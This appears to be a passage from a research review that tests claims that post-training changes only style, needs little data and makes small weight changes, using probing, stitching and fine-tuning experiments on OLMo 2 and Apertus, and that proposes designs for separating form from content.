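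Two of the hybrids in the table fall well outside the range of their parents, so stitching has effects of its own. Laubrock ran a control on factual statements, which both versions judged about equally well, and those hybrids stayed close to their parents. But those judgements were far from chance, so a small disturbance would matter less. Stitching therefore shows which layers can carry the change into another model, not where the model computes it. On the chats, the early base layers again removed the effect of fine-tuning, but the first eight SFT layers did not produce it. Patching below the middle of the network showed that the text's own activations carried part of the difference in Apertus, between a fifth and two-thirds at most layers, but none in OLMo 2.

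### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the main analyses on public data, with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." On this data, post-training improved the models' answers. Probes on the base models identified every true statement, but the base models' own answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, $d'$ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest value the test allows, for Apertus. Stitching localized the improvement to the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16.

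In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus and two Gemma models, the highest share was between 19% and 45%. Fine-tuning had changed how the models represent the statement, although the probes at the last position were perfect before and after. Laubrock also trained a different probe on statements without "not" and applied it to negated ones. It sorted them the wrong way round in both base models and the right way round after fine-tuning, which hinted at the change. The base models apparently encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation.

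### Two thousand labelled judgements

The last part of the study changed the training data. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 judgements of German news texts. The same texts had correct labels in one condition, random labels in another, and in a third, labels that followed a stereotype that formal texts come from an AI. Another condition paired these texts with an unrelated question about their topic. The table shows the resulting $d'$, averaged over three training runs.

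| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels | Stereotype | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chats, because the cues for AI authorship differ between news and chats. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news also sorted the chats the wrong way round ($d'$ of −0.44). Its scores correlated with the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The model had apparently learned to use a signal for AI-written news that the base model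 already represented, and applied it to chats, where it is misleading.

Probes on the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last position, their $d'$ fell by up to 2.09 after fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on random labels also changed the activations at that position considerably, although it hardly changed the model's answers.

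### How far the study separates the claims

Every answer is a single word, so the form stayed fixed, but post-training still changed how well the answers tracked the facts. The claim that post-training changes only style is therefore literally false for these judgements. The weaker claim, that the base model could readily have produced the content, is better supported because the base models already contained the information. But they did not use it readily. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the Gemma 3 4B base model reached a $d'$ of only 0.48 on the chats.

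Whether the small-change claim is true depends on the token position. Measured by probe transfer, the authorship signal changed little at the text positions but a lot at the answer position. Laubrock didn't measure how far the weights moved, so the stitching results show where the relevant weights are but not how large the update was.

The news task needs at most 1,994 examples, and fewer might be enough, since the experiment used only one dataset size. The same examples made the model worse on chats, so whether the small-data claim holds depends on the test, even when the model and dataset are fixed.

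The study has one author, and others cannot repeat its central tests because the authorship texts are private. They can rerun the main analyses of negated statements with a public script, but post-training improved the answers on those statements. They can use it to confirm that answers and representations diverge, but not that post-training makes judgements worse. The fall in $d'$ also depends on the prompt, and three of the six clearest decreases did not hold up under a different wording. A user might not have noticed many of the decreases, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same one-word answer to over 95% of the texts, and only the strength of its preference varied. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 model, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

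### Four further designs

Not every claim makes a prediction for every experiment. Where the table says "none", the outcome is no evidence for or against that claim.

| Design | Small-data claim | Small-change claim | Style-only claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning curves for style and content | Both curves reach the target within the stated number of examples | None for the curves, but the final update is below the stated size | Only the style curve rises |
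| Answers rewritten into one style and graded blind | None | None | Graders find the same content in the base and aligned answers |
| Weight update scaled up and down | None | The full update is below the stated size, whatever the curves look like | The style score changes with the scale and the content score doesn't |
| Prompted base model against tuned model in unfamiliar situations | A model tuned on few examples does as well as one tuned on many | None | Weaker version: both models give the same content |

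**Learning curves.** Raghavendra and colleagues drew an early version of these curves in 2024, but counted format errors only among wrong answers. As accuracy rises, wrong answers become fewer, so this count can fall even if the model gets no better at the format. Scoring form and content separately on every answer is safer. Donoway and colleagues likewise warn that scoring the full output mixes learning a format with acquiring a capability. The mix-up can be large. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) studies models revising their own answers and finds that nearly every large change in accuracy came from whether the grading program could extract an answer at all.

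Among recent work, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) comes nearest to telling the three claims apart. Over 2,000 further training steps, the share of answers with the required tags rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, and accuracy under a lenient score, which apparently ignores the tags, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Most of the change was in the format, but the content improved too. Because the study varied the number of training steps and not the number of examples, it doesn't test the small-data claim.

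It also found that an early plateau in accuracy came from a falling learning rate and disappeared when the rate stayed constant. *The Imitation Game* (2026) concludes that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches surface format because benchmark scores levelled off within about 800 steps. Without a separate measure of format, that plateau could have other causes, such as a falling learning rate.

Some researchers have tried training on form alone. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds that a 1-billion-parameter model can learn the required structure from minimal examples, and that later reinforcement learning improves its reasoning. But a dataset that contains only form is hard to make. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes worked solutions with the numbers masked, and acknowledges that the remaining words still give information about how to approach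 the task.

Another experiment keeps the post-training fixed and varies the pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026) did this with checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, on a benchmark of how-to instructions. Supervised fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the checkpoint a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. A weak checkpoint can probably learn a format about as well as a strong one, so format alone probably doesn't explain the larger gains.

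**Rewriting.** In this design, a third model rewrites all answers in the same plain style, and graders compare them without knowing which model wrote which. The recent studies that use such rewriting apply it to other texts. *Content vs. Form* (2026) used a model to rewrite student essays in more uniform styles, then used GPT-4o to discard any version whose content had changed. This controls for style, but discarding could distort a comparison of base and aligned models. If rambling answers are harder to rewrite faithfully, the check removes the base model's worst answers. Researchers should therefore report the discards for each model.

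The rewriting rules should also preserve content. Those in *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of automated peer review, forbid adding or omitting anything and require statements about earlier work to keep their degree of certainty. Certainty also matters in medical or legal advice, where changing "may be safe" to "is safe" changes the content. The experiment should also test the graders on pairs of answers that differ only in substance, such as those described in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026). Graders who miss the difference in these pairs would also miss a difference in substance between a base model's answers and an aligned model's.

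**Scaling the update.** Researchers can move a model gradually from its base version to its aligned version and beyond:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Multiplying the fine-tuning update by $\alpha$ scales its size in proportion, giving the base model at $\alpha = 0$ and the aligned model at $\alpha = 1$. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses nearly the right set-up, but on robots. It scores style (how high the robot carries an object) separately from task success, and compares different updates at equal distance from the original weights. Taking the same measurements on a chat model would test the style-only claim directly.

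Existing work on language models measures content more thoroughly than style. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends base and instruction-tuned models and tests their accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to the summary in *EpiCaR* (2026), some blends are more accurate than either parent. In *OPDArena* (2026), moving a fine-tuned model part of the way back to its base often kept much of the gain on the trained task and recovered accuracy on others. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model became worse at finding answers in a given text after training on a judge's rewards. Averaging its weights with its parent's recovered 41% of the drop, while going beyond $\alpha = 1$ made the drop 36% larger. These results suggest that content changes along with $\alpha$.

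Extreme values of $\alpha$ can break the format. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), format errors dominated in a 7B coding model below $\alpha = -1$. The method for scoring content has to handle badly formatted answers, or it will count format errors as changes in content.

**Unfamiliar situations.** A prompted base model may match a tuned one on ordinary questions only because both can imitate familiar answers. A more informative test would give both models the same examples, then present kinds of situation that appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. In *RIDE* (2025), the base version of Mistral 7B, prompted with carefully restyled examples, beat its instruction-tuned version on three existing alignment datasets. Lake and colleagues also used ordinary questions.

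*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned models on mathematics problems and medical calculations. Base models did better on the medical calculations, and the tuned models' scores fell sharply when the mathematics problems were altered. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the base models scored higher without examples in the prompt, and the tuned models caught up only with examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), however, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was much better than the base version at sorting bank customers' questions when both had identical prompts. Both studies compare developers' released models, so neither controls what the tuned models had seen in training. They also test reasoning and classification, not how a model treats people in a new situation.

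### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose researchers want a base model to tell people whether two medicines are safe to take together. They choose 2,000 new pairs of medicines, half of them safe, and decide in advance how to score form and content. An answer has the right form if it gives the verdict in the first sentence and then one reason. To score content, a program appends "The verdict is" to each answer, whatever its layout, and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the word a pharmacist chose, "safe" or "unsafe".

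The aligned model is the version trained on 50,000 examples. The researchers agree to count each claim as true under these conditions:

- *Small data*: a version trained on 1,000 selected examples comes within 3 points of the aligned model on both scores.
- *Small change*: the aligned model's update has a relative norm of at most 1%.
- *Style only*: the aligned model's content score is within 3 points of the base model's.

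With 2,000 questions, 3 points is about two standard errors for the difference between two scores near 70%. Four possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Right form: base / 1,000 / 50,000 | Right verdict: base / 1,000 / 50,000 | Relative norm | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 97% / 98% | 70% / 71% / 71% | 0.4% | None |
| B | 20% / 97% / 98% | 70% / 72% / 91% | 0.4% | Small data, style only |
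| C | 20% / 97% / 98% | 70% / 90% / 91% | 0.4% | Style only |
| D | 20% / 97% / 98% | 70% / 71% / 71% | 6% | Small change |

The form scores are the same in all four rows, so researchers who measured only form could not tell the outcomes apart. In outcome B, the model would look fully trained to them after 1,000 examples, even though it still gives the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs. Outcome B refutes the small-data claim only for these 1,000 examples, so researchers would also have to try other selections.

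In outcome D, the researchers might scale the update to a tenth of its size, reducing its norm to 0.6%, and find both scores unchanged. The small-change claim would still be false, because it is about the original trained model.

Outcomes B and C refute the literal style-only claim but leave the weaker version open. To test it, the researchers could give the base model a prompt with 20 examples. If it then gets 90% of the verdicts right, the base model could already produce the content, and training made the prompt unnecessary. If the best of many prompts reaches only 73%, that is evidence against the weaker version too. The researchers should also compute $d'$ for the verdicts. A model that labeled too many pairs "safe" can gain accuracy just by using that label less often, but $d'$ rises only if the model gets better at distinguishing safe pairs from unsafe ones.
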